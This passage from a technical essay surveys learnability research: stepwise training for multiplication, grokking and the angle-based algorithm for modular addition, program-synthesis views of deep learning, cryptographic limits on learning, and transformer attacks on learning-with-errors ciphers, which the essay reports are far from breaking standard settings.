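The method does not always work. Training on seven-digit numbers failed when the trainers removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. On nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, and one of them failed. With eleven digits, the model could do without some of the steps but not all. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that supervising each hidden step separately makes this kind of training more stable.

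Networks can sometimes learn multiplication from answers alone, despite the zeros in the last column. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM-2B, a model with two billion weights that reached 95% accuracy on four-digit numbers and 90% on five-digit numbers without any steps. They also cite work by Ruoqi Shen and colleagues in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. In both cases the training data mixed shorter and longer numbers, as Wang and colleagues recommend based on their theory.

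### Inside the network that multiplies

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on the same 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. Each had two layers with four attention heads per layer. The one trained with worked steps that were gradually removed reached 100% accuracy. The other, trained only on answers, reached about 1%, although it got 81% of individual digits right, and a 12-layer network did no better. GPT-2 Small reached 29% on the same task, but it had already been trained on ordinary text and saw ten times as many problems.

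Long multiplication makes each digit of the answer depend on many digits of the input. Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens, and so on. The hundreds digit of the product is the last digit of

a₂b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₀b₂ + the carry from the tens.

This running sum also determines the next carry, so a network that has it needs nothing else from the earlier columns.

In the successful network, each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each number and stores information about that pair at an earlier position in the sequence. When the network reaches an output digit, the second layer retrieves the stored pairs needed to compute it. Using a linear formula, Bai and colleagues could estimate the running sum much more accurately from this network's internal values than from the failed network's. They also found that the successful network represents the ten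 digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

The failed network quickly learned the first two digits of the reversed answer and the last one, and later the third, but it never learned the four in between. Its errors on those four digits kept producing gradients but stopped shrinking, and Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled in a local optimum.

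The researchers then supplied the missing information directly by training two heads in the second layer to also predict the running sum for each digit of the answer, which added eight numbers per problem. The network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. It developed a similar system of stored pairs, but one of its heads attended to all the relevant digits at once, so the two training methods produced somewhat different internal circuits.

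*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to require connections between distant digits only because numbers are written in a single line. It says that if the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, every step is local and 321 weights are enough. On either account, someone who understood multiplication supplied part of the solution, whether as written steps, an extra training target or a helpful layout.

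### What the model inherits from its data

After the last written step is removed, the successful network has the same architecture as the failed one and receives the same kind of question. It relies on an internal circuit that training on answers alone did not find, even after 60 passes through the data. An observer with only the architecture and the list of problems and answers could not reproduce that circuit by ordinary training. The elementary bound still holds, because the two networks had different data and the search was easy with the worked steps.

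The multiplication circuit, however, is not intractable to find. Long multiplication is a well-known method, and mixing shorter numbers into the training data can also lead a network to a solution. A pseudorandom function, by contrast, is intractable to find under standard assumptions. A model that learned one from a record of every gate would rely on a secret that no efficient search could recover from the function's inputs and outputs. Wies and colleagues' theorem covers a model that still writes out the gate-by-gate steps when it runs. It is less clear whether a developer could then remove those steps, as Deng and colleagues did for multiplication, because a network with a fixed number of layers may not have room for such a long computation.

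### Text written by people

Textbooks, proofs and explanations of computer programs contain many worked steps, but they rarely meet the conditions of these theorems because writers leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. How much this matters depends on whether they all leave out the same steps. In the ten-bit example, suppose each text omits each running result with probability one half. Any two consecutive results still appear together in a quarter of the texts, so the learner needs roughly four times as many texts. If every text omits the results after bits 5, 6, 7 and 8, the learner has to find five new bits at once, among about 23 million possibilities, and more text of the same kind does not supply the missing results.

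Occasional mistakes do less harm. If each running result has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the right pair still matches at least 82% of the time, while a wrong pair matches about half the time. Without the steps, learning a large parity from labels with the same error rate is believed to be intractable.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Deng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on these problems. It solved 68% when it wrote out its steps, 51% after training that gradually removed the steps, and 38% after training on answers alone. For another model, Phi-3 3.8B, gradual removal scored only 31%, compared with 28% for answers alone. The steps left a lasting benefit, but it was much smaller than in multiplication. This is only a partial test of human writing, because the original collection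 has about 7,500 training problems and Deng and colleagues used a version expanded to 378,000.

Human text can also contain the result of a search without a method for repeating it. A model trained on the two prime factors of a large number can use them later, but they do not help it factor the next number. No efficient factoring method for ordinary computers is known, so no writer can supply the worked steps of one. Someone who chose the primes first could write out the multiplication, but those steps only lead from the factors to the product. Many published proofs similarly give the steps needed to check a theorem but omit most of the failed attempts that came before it, so a model trained on them gets far more examples of checking than of searching.

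## The algorithm networks learn for modular addition

Small networks can sometimes find a method that appears nowhere in their data, even without the worked steps that helped with multiplication. The best-understood example is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which equals 126 and leaves a remainder of 13.

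### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of arithmetic, mostly modulo 97. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. A network trained on half the division table got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million steps to master those examples. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

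A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

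### Numbers as angles

The network adds numbers by adding angles, much like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. These add up to 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock. This is correct because 9 + 7 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. Finding the remainder takes no separate step, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

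The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If a, b and c now stand for the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the calculation is:

| Step | Formula | For 9 + 7 on a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Look up both inputs | cos a, sin a; cos b, sin b | 0, −1; −0.87, −0.5 |
| Combine the cosines and sines | cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b | −0.5 |
| | sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b | 0.87 |
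| Score every possible answer | cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c | 1 for 4; 0.87 for 3 and 5; −1 for 10 |

The lookup happens in the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers. The attention heads and hidden units do the multiplications in the middle rows. Since cos c and sin c are constants for each possible answer, the output weights can store them.

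With 113 positions on the dial, neighbouring answers score almost the same. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the result. The network solves this by using several dials. On dial k, each number is k/113 of a turn further round than the one before. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the five scores.

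For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 on every dial. The wrong answer 21 is off by 8. It scores 0.998 on dial 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn, but −0.990 on dial 35. If all five dials count equally, the correct answer totals 5, while 21 totals about 1.4. No wrong answer totals more than about 2.6.

### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing or replacing parts of the network. Removing any one of the five dials from the network's output made the error much larger. Deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also found ten directions in the hidden units' activity that carry the cosines and sines of the five dials. Deleting those ten made the network do worse than assigning every answer the same probability.

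Of the network's 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the cosines and sines of a single dial, and replacing them with that formula raised the error by only 3%. The other 79 fit less well, so the explanation is not complete for every unit. But the five dials account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and few trained networks have been explained this thoroughly.

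Networks vary in how they combine the angles. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms, Clock and Pizza, that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in transformers trained on modular addition. Clock multiplies cosines and sines as above. Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial. For 9 and 7, the midpoint is in the direction of 8 o'clock, or 240°, and doubling that angle gives 480°, which again is 4 o'clock. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Using several dials helps here too, because numbers opposite each other on one dial usually aren't on another.

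*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, for which ordinary sines and cosines are not enough. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions to modular addition all implement a single abstract algorithm.

### Was the algorithm hard to find?

The algorithm was easy to find by the elementary bound. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network from five different random starts, and it learned a version of the algorithm every time. So did every other network that they trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and that generalised correctly. The main network has about 227,000 weights, so training it until it had fully generalised took roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than a trillionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

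Training succeeds even though there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in the missing 70% of the table, and the training examples rule out none of them. One reason is probably that many solutions are acceptable. There are 56 distinct dials and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, and runs from different starts settled on different sets, some with only three or four dials. A hidden parity function, by contrast, has only one right set of bits. Partial progress also helps in modular addition, because even a faint version of one dial gives the correct answer a higher score than most wrong ones.

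Other tables were much harder. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which a one-line program can compute. The networks memorised the examples but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Addition also becomes difficult when each sum has many terms with secret multipliers and small random errors, and some modern ciphers depend on that difficulty.

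Networks also take longer to generalise when they have less training data. Power and colleagues found that near the smallest workable training sets, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% on a table of ways to rearrange five objects.

### A gradual change behind a sudden one

Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had been forming for thousands of passes before the jump in accuracy, so the network had not stumbled on it after a long random search. They measured the network's error when it used only the five dials, and its error on the training examples when it could not use them. Barak and colleagues found similar hidden progress on parity.

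During the first 1,400 passes, removing the dials made no difference, because the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network's error on the training examples stayed flat, but removing the dials hurt its performance more and more, so it was coming to depend on them. Its error when using only the dials also began to fall. Accuracy on new pairs jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Until then, the memorised answers had been interfering with the algorithm on those pairs.

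These measurements require knowing which dials the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### Why training prefers the algorithm

Memorising and the algorithm both fit the training examples, so something else must explain why networks learn the algorithm. The leading explanation is that the algorithm needs smaller weights. Memorising each additional pair requires more weight, while the algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Weight decay therefore favours the algorithm once there is enough data.

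The effect of training set size fits this account. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise within 40,000 passes when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs. With 30% to 50% they memorised first and generalised later, and with 60% or more they generalised at once. With modulus 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, the usual weight decay was too weak to make the networks generalise, but five times as much was enough.

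Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this account in 2023 and used it to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if it trains further on a small enough set of examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their experiments confirmed the prediction. This is stronger evidence for the account than a good fit to known results would be, because nobody had looked for ungrokking before.

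Weight decay can't fully explain why these networks generalise, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without it or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), but Power and colleagues' network generalised in a million-step run on division that used no weight decay. The noise from that run's small random batches may have had a similar effect.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by plotting error against the overall size of the weights. Training error is high only when the weights are small, while test error is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training examples quickly, but its weights can then take a long time to shrink into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Miller, O'Neill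 and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a model has discovered an algorithm.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Zach Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, uses modular addition to illustrate the hypothesis that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. He defines a program as a computation built from small pieces that each take only a few inputs, as in a Boolean circuit. He says the idea is not new, and Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, had already debated a version of it.

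The ideal form of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every possible program, discards those that do not reproduce the data so far, and combines the predictions of the rest, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After 01010101, the short programs that repeat "01" forever outweigh longer ones that continue differently, so the prediction is 0. Over any sequence, the total error exceeds that of any computable method by at most a constant, which depends on how long a program that method needs.

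No computer can carry this out exactly, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will ever produce another output. Limiting each program's running time removes that obstacle but leaves too many candidates, since each bit added to the length doubles their number. Even if testing a program took one operation, 2⁹⁰ operations would cover only programs of up to about 90 bits, or 11 characters of text. Under standard assumptions, Hirahara's theorem, which van Rooij and colleagues used, also rules out any cleverer method that is efficient and always succeeds. So if deep learning is a tractable search for programs, it must fail on some data that short programs explain.

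Furman therefore has to explain what he calls the search problem. Training only measures the error and takes small steps to reduce it, so it is unclear how it could favour simple programs or find them so quickly. He argues that the answer probably lies in how a network's weights determine the function it computes, because the formula for calculating the error from that function is simple and much the same for all kinds of model. He suggests that programs with parts in common may lie close together in the space of weights, with simpler ones on the way to more complex ones. Training could then build a program piece by piece. This would fit the way networks learn staircase functions, one term at a time, but Furman calls the idea speculative.

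### Singular learning theory

Furman hopes to make the hypothesis precise with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. For example, if a hidden unit never fires, changing its outgoing weights has no effect, and the network behaves like a smaller one.

The theory measures how much room a solution has, meaning how many nearby weight settings work almost as well. Suppose a model has two weights between −1 and 1, and its error is w₁² + w₂². The settings with error below 10⁻⁶ form a tiny disc. If the error is only w₁², the second weight has no effect, and those settings form a thin strip with more than a thousand times the area. For a small error limit ε, the area is proportional to ε in the first case and to ε to the power ½ in the second. This exponent, called the local learning coefficient,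 is lower for solutions with more room.

A Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting by how well it fits the data, so it favours solutions that more settings produce. Furman thinks gradient descent has a similar preference because the gradient is zero in directions that don't affect the function, which makes it difficult for training to leave regions with many such directions. However, the classical theorems cover only the Bayesian learner, and the difference between the two matters for intractable problems.

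Two recent theoretical papers do not establish what training can find. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves that as one such machine gets deeper, the distribution of its outputs moves towards the one Solomonoff used, which favours simple outputs, before collapsing to "always true" and "always false". This describes what the machine tends to produce, not what training would find. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, argues that every efficiently computable function breaks down into functions of a few inputs, and that this explains why training is tractable. But pseudorandom functions also break down this way, and they are intractable to learn.

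### Objections and replies

Commenters on Furman's essay also raised this problem. One pointed out that networks learn parity only slowly, even though it has a compact solution. Furman agreed and gave pseudorandom functions as a clearer case, saying that a Bayesian learner with unlimited computation could find one but gradient descent would "basically never" do so. This concession makes the hypothesis much more plausible, but it also means that simplicity alone can't determine what training finds. Furman does not yet have a rule for which simple programs training can find.

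Another commenter, Artemy, objected that a network is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture and precision have the same length. He thought the claim was really about simple functions. Furman replied that between the weights and the function there is an "effective program", which can be much simpler than the number of weights suggests. Two networks may compute the same function by different methods and then respond differently to further training, so the method matters. Furman acknowledges that there is no satisfactory definition of an effective program yet. Artemy also noted that a universal preference for simplicity would make it hard to explain why architecture and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) matter so much.

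A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab thought the essay amounted to little more than the claim that programs are fancy curves. Furman replied that fitting a polynomial is not a search over programs in any interesting sense, whereas a network can represent almost any efficient computation and still finds useful ones. The commenter then wondered whether anyone seriously disagreed. The disagreement may only become clear once the hypothesis can be used to predict which tasks networks will fail to learn.

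### From small networks to large ones

The work on modular addition shows that gradient descent can find a precise algorithm from questions and answers alone, but not how often it does. Nanda and colleagues caution that their network solves one simple task with a single internal circuit, while larger models use many larger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. They could also test every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

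Furman offers the image-recognition network InceptionV1 as a more realistic example. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how its car detector combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Furman admits that results this clean are rare, but argues that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. He compares this to a study that applied neuroscience methods to the chip in an early Atari games console and failed to reveal how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. The comparison is fair, but it means that failing to find a program in a network would not be evidence against his hypothesis, so the hypothesis needs to be tested in other ways.

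Language models must also learn many facts that no short rule can generate, such as people's birthdays. In the modular addition network, weight decay could remove the memorised answers because the algorithm made them unnecessary. A language model needs its memorised facts, so even if it has learned equally neat algorithms, training does not favour removing everything else.

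## Training networks to recover cryptographic secrets

For some functions that a small network could compute, any efficient training method that learned them would also break a cipher. This is the strongest evidence that some representable functions cannot be learned. The lower bound for parity covers only methods that work from averages, and the difficulty of fitting a three-unit network disappears when the developer adds enough units. Cryptographic hardness applies to every efficient method and to networks of any practical size, and much of it depends on the security of ciphers that experts have spent decades trying to break.

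A network can compute a pseudorandom function with a fixed key by copying its Boolean circuit gate by gate. If x and y are bits, the ReLU max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y", while 1 − x computes "not x", and these two gates can build any Boolean circuit. The widely used cipher AES takes tens of thousands of gates, so a network much smaller than a modern language model could encrypt with one particular AES key. Nobody knows how to predict new AES outputs from earlier ones with much less work than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

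### How a learner would break a cipher

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), applied this reasoning to public-key ciphers, which let anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key decrypt it. An attacker can create as many training examples as they want by encrypting random messages with the public key. In each example, the input is the encrypted message and the label is one bit of the original. The decryption circuit with the private key built in is small and fits all these examples. A learner that always succeeds when such a circuit exists must therefore return a good predictor, which the attacker can use to predict the same bit of an intercepted message.

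The predictor can take any form, so the attacker does not need to recover the key. The predictor does not have to be very accurate either. For RSA, the best-known public-key cipher, cryptographers had already shown that anyone who could guess the last bit of a message noticeably better than chance could recover the whole message.

RSA decryption raises the encrypted message to a secret power, which seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant made the target function simpler by adding to the input some numbers that anyone can compute. Suppose the modulus is 55, the public power is 3 and the message is 2, which encrypts to 2³ = 8. Raising 8 to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by repeated squaring modulo 55 gives 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36. The private power is 27, or 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, so decryption multiplies all of these numbers except 26. The product is 41,472, which leaves a remainder of 2 when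 divided by 55. If the input includes these numbers, the only secret is which of them to multiply, much as the only secret in a parity function is which bits to add. The hardness result therefore extends to quite simple functions, including networks of threshold units with a small, fixed number of layers.

### Hardness for shallow networks

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves similar results for shallow ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. The proofs assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. These stretch a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

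For example, a generator might look up five positions in the seed, add the first three bits to the product of the last two, and output 1 if the total is odd. With the seed 101101 and positions 1, 3, 4, 2 and 6, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 × 1 = 3, so the output is 1. In the matching learning problem, the seed is a fixed secret, each input names five positions, and the label is the generator's output. A learner that predicted the labels better than chance would show that the output wasn't random. Daniely and Vardi show that even ReLU networks whose number of hidden units grows arbitrarily slowly with input size are hard to learn if the inputs may follow any distribution. Researchers have studied their assumption extensively, but it has had less practical testing than the security of ciphers in daily use.

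Error-free labels do not remove the difficulty. In 2022, Sitan Chen and colleagues studied ReLU networks with two hidden layers, Gaussian inputs and exact labels. They proved that statistical-query learners need more than a polynomial number of queries. This bound depends on no unproven assumption, but it applies only to statistical-query learners. For other kinds of learner, they proved hardness under a cryptographic assumption about lattices. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical-query arguments on a more practical-looking task, a document search that a small ReLU network can perform perfectly but that statistical-query learners cannot learn efficiently.

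In all these proofs, the target network's weights encode a secret. They do not imply that a typical small network is hard to learn.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case. A cipher that failed for one key in ten would be useless, so its designers need typical keys and messages to be hard to recover. A learner therefore cannot rely on getting an easy instance, though it might with Blum and Rivest's fitting problem. Average-case hardness is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

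NP-hardness alone gives a weaker kind of result. In the formula problem that Blanc and colleagues constructed, learning is intractable only while examples are scarce, whereas a pseudorandom function stays unlearnable however many examples the learner has time to read. The proof by Blanc and colleagues avoids the barrier that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao identified because it relies on the limit on examples. They also adapted it to uniformly random inputs, but the result is still worst-case over formulas, so an efficient learner must fail on some formulas, though perhaps not on typical ones.

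Blanc and colleagues also found an exact link between NP-hardness and learning. Pitt and Valiant had observed that if efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, efficient learners could learn almost all commonly studied classes of functions from close to the minimum number of examples. Blanc and colleagues proved the converse. If no such algorithms exist, there is a class of functions that can be learned in principle from a fixed number of examples, but that no efficient learner can learn from any fixed number. For models trained on trillions of tokens, difficulties that more data can remove usually matter less than those that persist.

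### Learning with errors

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so engineers are replacing it with ciphers based on other problems. One of the most important is learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers. The attacker sees many random lists a, whose n coefficients lie between 0 and q − 1, and for each one the value

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q),

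where e is a small random error. The task is to find s. With q = 29 and the secret 1, 0, 1, 1, three of these sums might be:

| Coefficients a | Sum without error | Remainder | Error | Value b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 3, 22, 9 | 14 + 22 + 9 = 45 | 16 | +1 | 17 |
| 5, 27, 11, 20 | 5 + 11 + 20 = 36 | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| 26, 8, 2, 13 | 26 + 2 + 13 = 41 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Anyone can check a guess at the secret by subtracting the sums it predicts from b. The correct secret leaves only the errors, 1, −1 and 0, while the wrong guess 1, 1, 1, 0 leaves 7, −8 and 5. Over many sums, the differences from a wrong guess spread across the whole range.

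The problem is hard because it combines errors with a modulus. Gaussian elimination would find the secret if there were no errors, and linear regression would find it despite the errors if there were no modulus. When the modulus q is 2, the problem becomes the noisy parity problem.

Regev proved that solving typical instances is at least as hard as solving the worst instances of certain lattice problems with a quantum computer, and later proofs extended this to ordinary computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and these problems involve finding unusually short vectors in it. Few average-case problems have such a guarantee. But the lattice problems require only approximate answers and are probably not NP-hard, so Regev's result does not show that cryptography is secure if P ≠ NP.

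### Training transformers on the sums

In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer could learn such a secret. They trained it to predict b from a, using many sums with the same secret. Once its predictions were better than chance, they changed one coefficient at a time. If the matching entry of the secret is 0, b does not depend on that coefficient, so a change in the prediction suggests that the entry is nonzero.

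The modulus q was a serious obstacle even without errors. When the secret could contain any integers from 0 to q − 1, the transformers learned exact sums with two entries for small moduli but failed with more entries.

Secrets with only a few 1s and the rest 0s were easier to recover. With a modulus of 251 and errors included, Wenger and colleagues recovered secrets with three 1s among as many as 128 entries, and with four 1s among 50. The runs took 1 to 69 hours on two GPUs and used 2 million to 53 million sums. As in the parity experiments, the network's error stayed flat for a long time before it fell. The secret usually became readable soon after the error started to fall, long before the network was accurate.

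These searches were small, since there are only 341,376 ways to place three 1s among 128 entries and a computer can check them all quickly. Wenger and colleagues did not claim that their method could attack real ciphers or was faster than existing ones. *NoMod* (2025), which proposes a rival attack with linear models, points out that the original method needs millions of sums and becomes less effective as secrets get longer or denser.

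Later versions of SALSA prepare the data by lattice reduction, a standard tool of cryptanalysis. Adding or subtracting sums that share a secret gives another sum with the same secret but a larger error. Lattice reduction looks for combinations in which most coefficients are small, so that the total wraps around the modulus less often. The attacker can produce millions of new sums from only 4n original ones. One version also represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, the representation that Nanda and colleagues' network learned in training.

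With this preparation, the attacks recovered secrets with 63 nonzero entries out of 512, at a modulus of 41 bits. A large modulus helps the attacker because lattice reduction can then shrink more of the coefficients, but the reduction still leaves some columns at full size. Niklas Nolte and colleagues discovered this pattern in 2024 and called the corresponding entries of the secret "cruel" and the rest "cool". For several years, the transformers recovered only secrets with at most three nonzero cruel entries.

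### Comparison with other attacks

Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, compared SALSA with three other attacks on the same secrets. One group of tests used the dimensions and modulus of Kyber, a system for exchanging encryption keys that the US standards agency NIST standardised in 2024. The smallest version of Kyber has secrets with 512 entries and a modulus of 3,329, which is 12 bits long. The researchers made the secrets artificially sparse and increased the number of nonzero entries until each attack failed:

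| Attack | Most nonzero entries | Successes at that number | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (SALSA) | 9 | 1 in 10 | 28 hours on 3,216 CPUs, then 8 hours on 256 GPUs |
| Cool and Cruel | 11 | 2 in 10 | 28 hours on 161 CPUs, then 0.1 hours on 256 GPUs |
| Meet in the middle | 4 | 2 in 10 | 0.5 hours on 50 CPUs, then 0.2 hours on one CPU |
| Direct lattice attack | none | none | over 1,100 hours on one CPU |

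Nolte and colleagues' own attack, Cool and Cruel, guesses the cruel entries by brute force and then calculates the cool ones. It recovered denser secrets than the transformer in every setting tested and needed about a twentieth as much prepared data. The meet-in-the-middle attack had an easier task, because it only had to distinguish the sums from random numbers.

Whether machine learning beats classical methods depends partly on whether Cool and Cruel counts as machine learning. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an AI attack because it calculates the cool entries by linear regression, while *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a method without machine learning. In the benchmark, the best transformer results were worse than those of Cool and Cruel, which trains no neural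 network.

Wenger and colleagues also recovered secrets with many more nonzero entries when the coefficients came from a poor random number generator. The proofs assume truly random coefficients, so a pattern left by careless engineering can make an otherwise intractable secret learnable.

### Larger datasets and denser secrets

Preparing the data takes more computation than any other part of these attacks. Saxena and colleagues published five large datasets so that other researchers would not have to repeat the work. The largest contains 400 million prepared sums with 256 coefficients each and took about 40 million CPU hours to produce.

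Alfarano and colleagues trained the transformer on larger datasets, repeated examples during training, and found a better way to calculate the cool entries. They recovered secrets with up to eight nonzero cruel entries. The table gives the largest number of nonzero entries recovered for secrets containing only 0s and 1s. Two of the earlier results, 9 and 22, are from Saxena and colleagues.

| Entries in the secret | Modulus | Earlier transformers | Cool and Cruel | Alfarano and colleagues |
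|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 512 | 28 bits | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 33 | 22 | 70 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 60 | 75 |

Training one transformer took about five days on a single GPU, and each new result is the best of 80 models. A record can also depend on an unusually easy secret whose nonzero entries happen to avoid the cruel region. Alfarano and colleagues therefore estimated the share of all secrets their method would recover, which shows the improvement more clearly than the records do. For 256 entries and a 20-bit modulus, they estimated that it would recover 98% of secrets with 33 nonzero entries, compared with 33% for an earlier version of SALSA. For secrets with 70 nonzero entries, their estimate was 38%.

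Another caution about the record of 75 is that it came from simulated data. To save the computation needed for lattice reduction, the researchers generated coefficients with the right spread and computed b from the known secret, which a real attacker could not do. The best result in that setting was 70 when they used sums that had gone through lattice reduction. In the other settings, real data was enough to match the records.

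Some of these successes are far beyond brute force. Alfarano and colleagues estimate that finding a secret with 75 nonzero entries among 512 by trial would take about 10⁹¹ attempts. But lattice reduction eliminates most of this search. In the 20-bit setting, it leaves 34 cruel entries, and there are only about 18 million ways to place eight 1s among them. The transformer narrows this smaller search using very noisy data, since the reduction makes the errors almost as spread out as random numbers.

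Without lattice reduction, the same method quickly becomes harder as the number of 1s in the secret grows. For secrets with 64 entries and a 20-bit modulus, Alfarano and colleagues recovered those with four 1s after training the transformer on 4 million noisy sums, each shown four times. Secrets with six 1s took 50 million sums, each shown 20 times. In a separate test on reduced data, larger networks with up to three times as many layers did not help.

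### Distance from the standards

In real use, most entries of a Kyber secret are nonzero. In Kyber's smallest version, a secret has 512 entries, each a random whole number from −3 to 3, and about 352 of them (69%) are typically nonzero. The attacks in the benchmark recovered secrets with at most 11 nonzero entries. The probability that a genuine secret would have so few is below one in 10²³⁰.

Lattice reduction also works poorly with such a small modulus. For a secret with 512 entries and a 12-bit modulus, Saxena and colleagues found that 411 columns stayed at full size. A typical Kyber secret would have about 280 nonzero entries in those columns, which could be arranged in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways, even before considering their values. Stronger lattice reduction would leave fewer full-size columns, but the computation it requires grows exponentially.

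The attacks are more relevant to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Some of these schemes use sparse secrets for speed, and Wenger and colleagues mention one with 64 nonzero entries among 16,384. The transformer experiments have so far reached only 1,024 entries. At that size, with the 26-bit modulus recommended for one standard setting, the benchmark's best result was recovering a secret with 11 nonzero entries. A standard secret of the same size, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, would have about 683 nonzero entries.

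As of April 2026, when Alfarano and colleagues published their results, none of these attacks had broken learning with errors at its standard settings. Alfarano and colleagues make no claims about other post-quantum systems, but believe their method would carry over to variants of learning with errors such as the one Kyber uses. The experiments were small by the standards of the largest AI companies, which is one reason they don't establish a permanent limit. The 40 million CPU hours amount to about 3 × 10²⁰ processor cycles, compared with nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra. Saxena and colleagues also cite theoretical arguments that machine learning has no inherent disadvantage in breaking ciphers. Abbe and Sandon's proof that a specially built network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm makes this plausible. But imitation helps only if an efficient attack exists, and nobody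 has published one for secrets as dense as Kyber's.

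## Reinforcement learning when correct answers are rare

In all the experiments so far, the training data supplied an answer to every question, even if some were wrong. Reinforcement learning supplies only problems and a score for each answer the model produces, so the model has to find a good answer before training can reinforce it. Developers use this method to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer against the known result or run a program on test cases.

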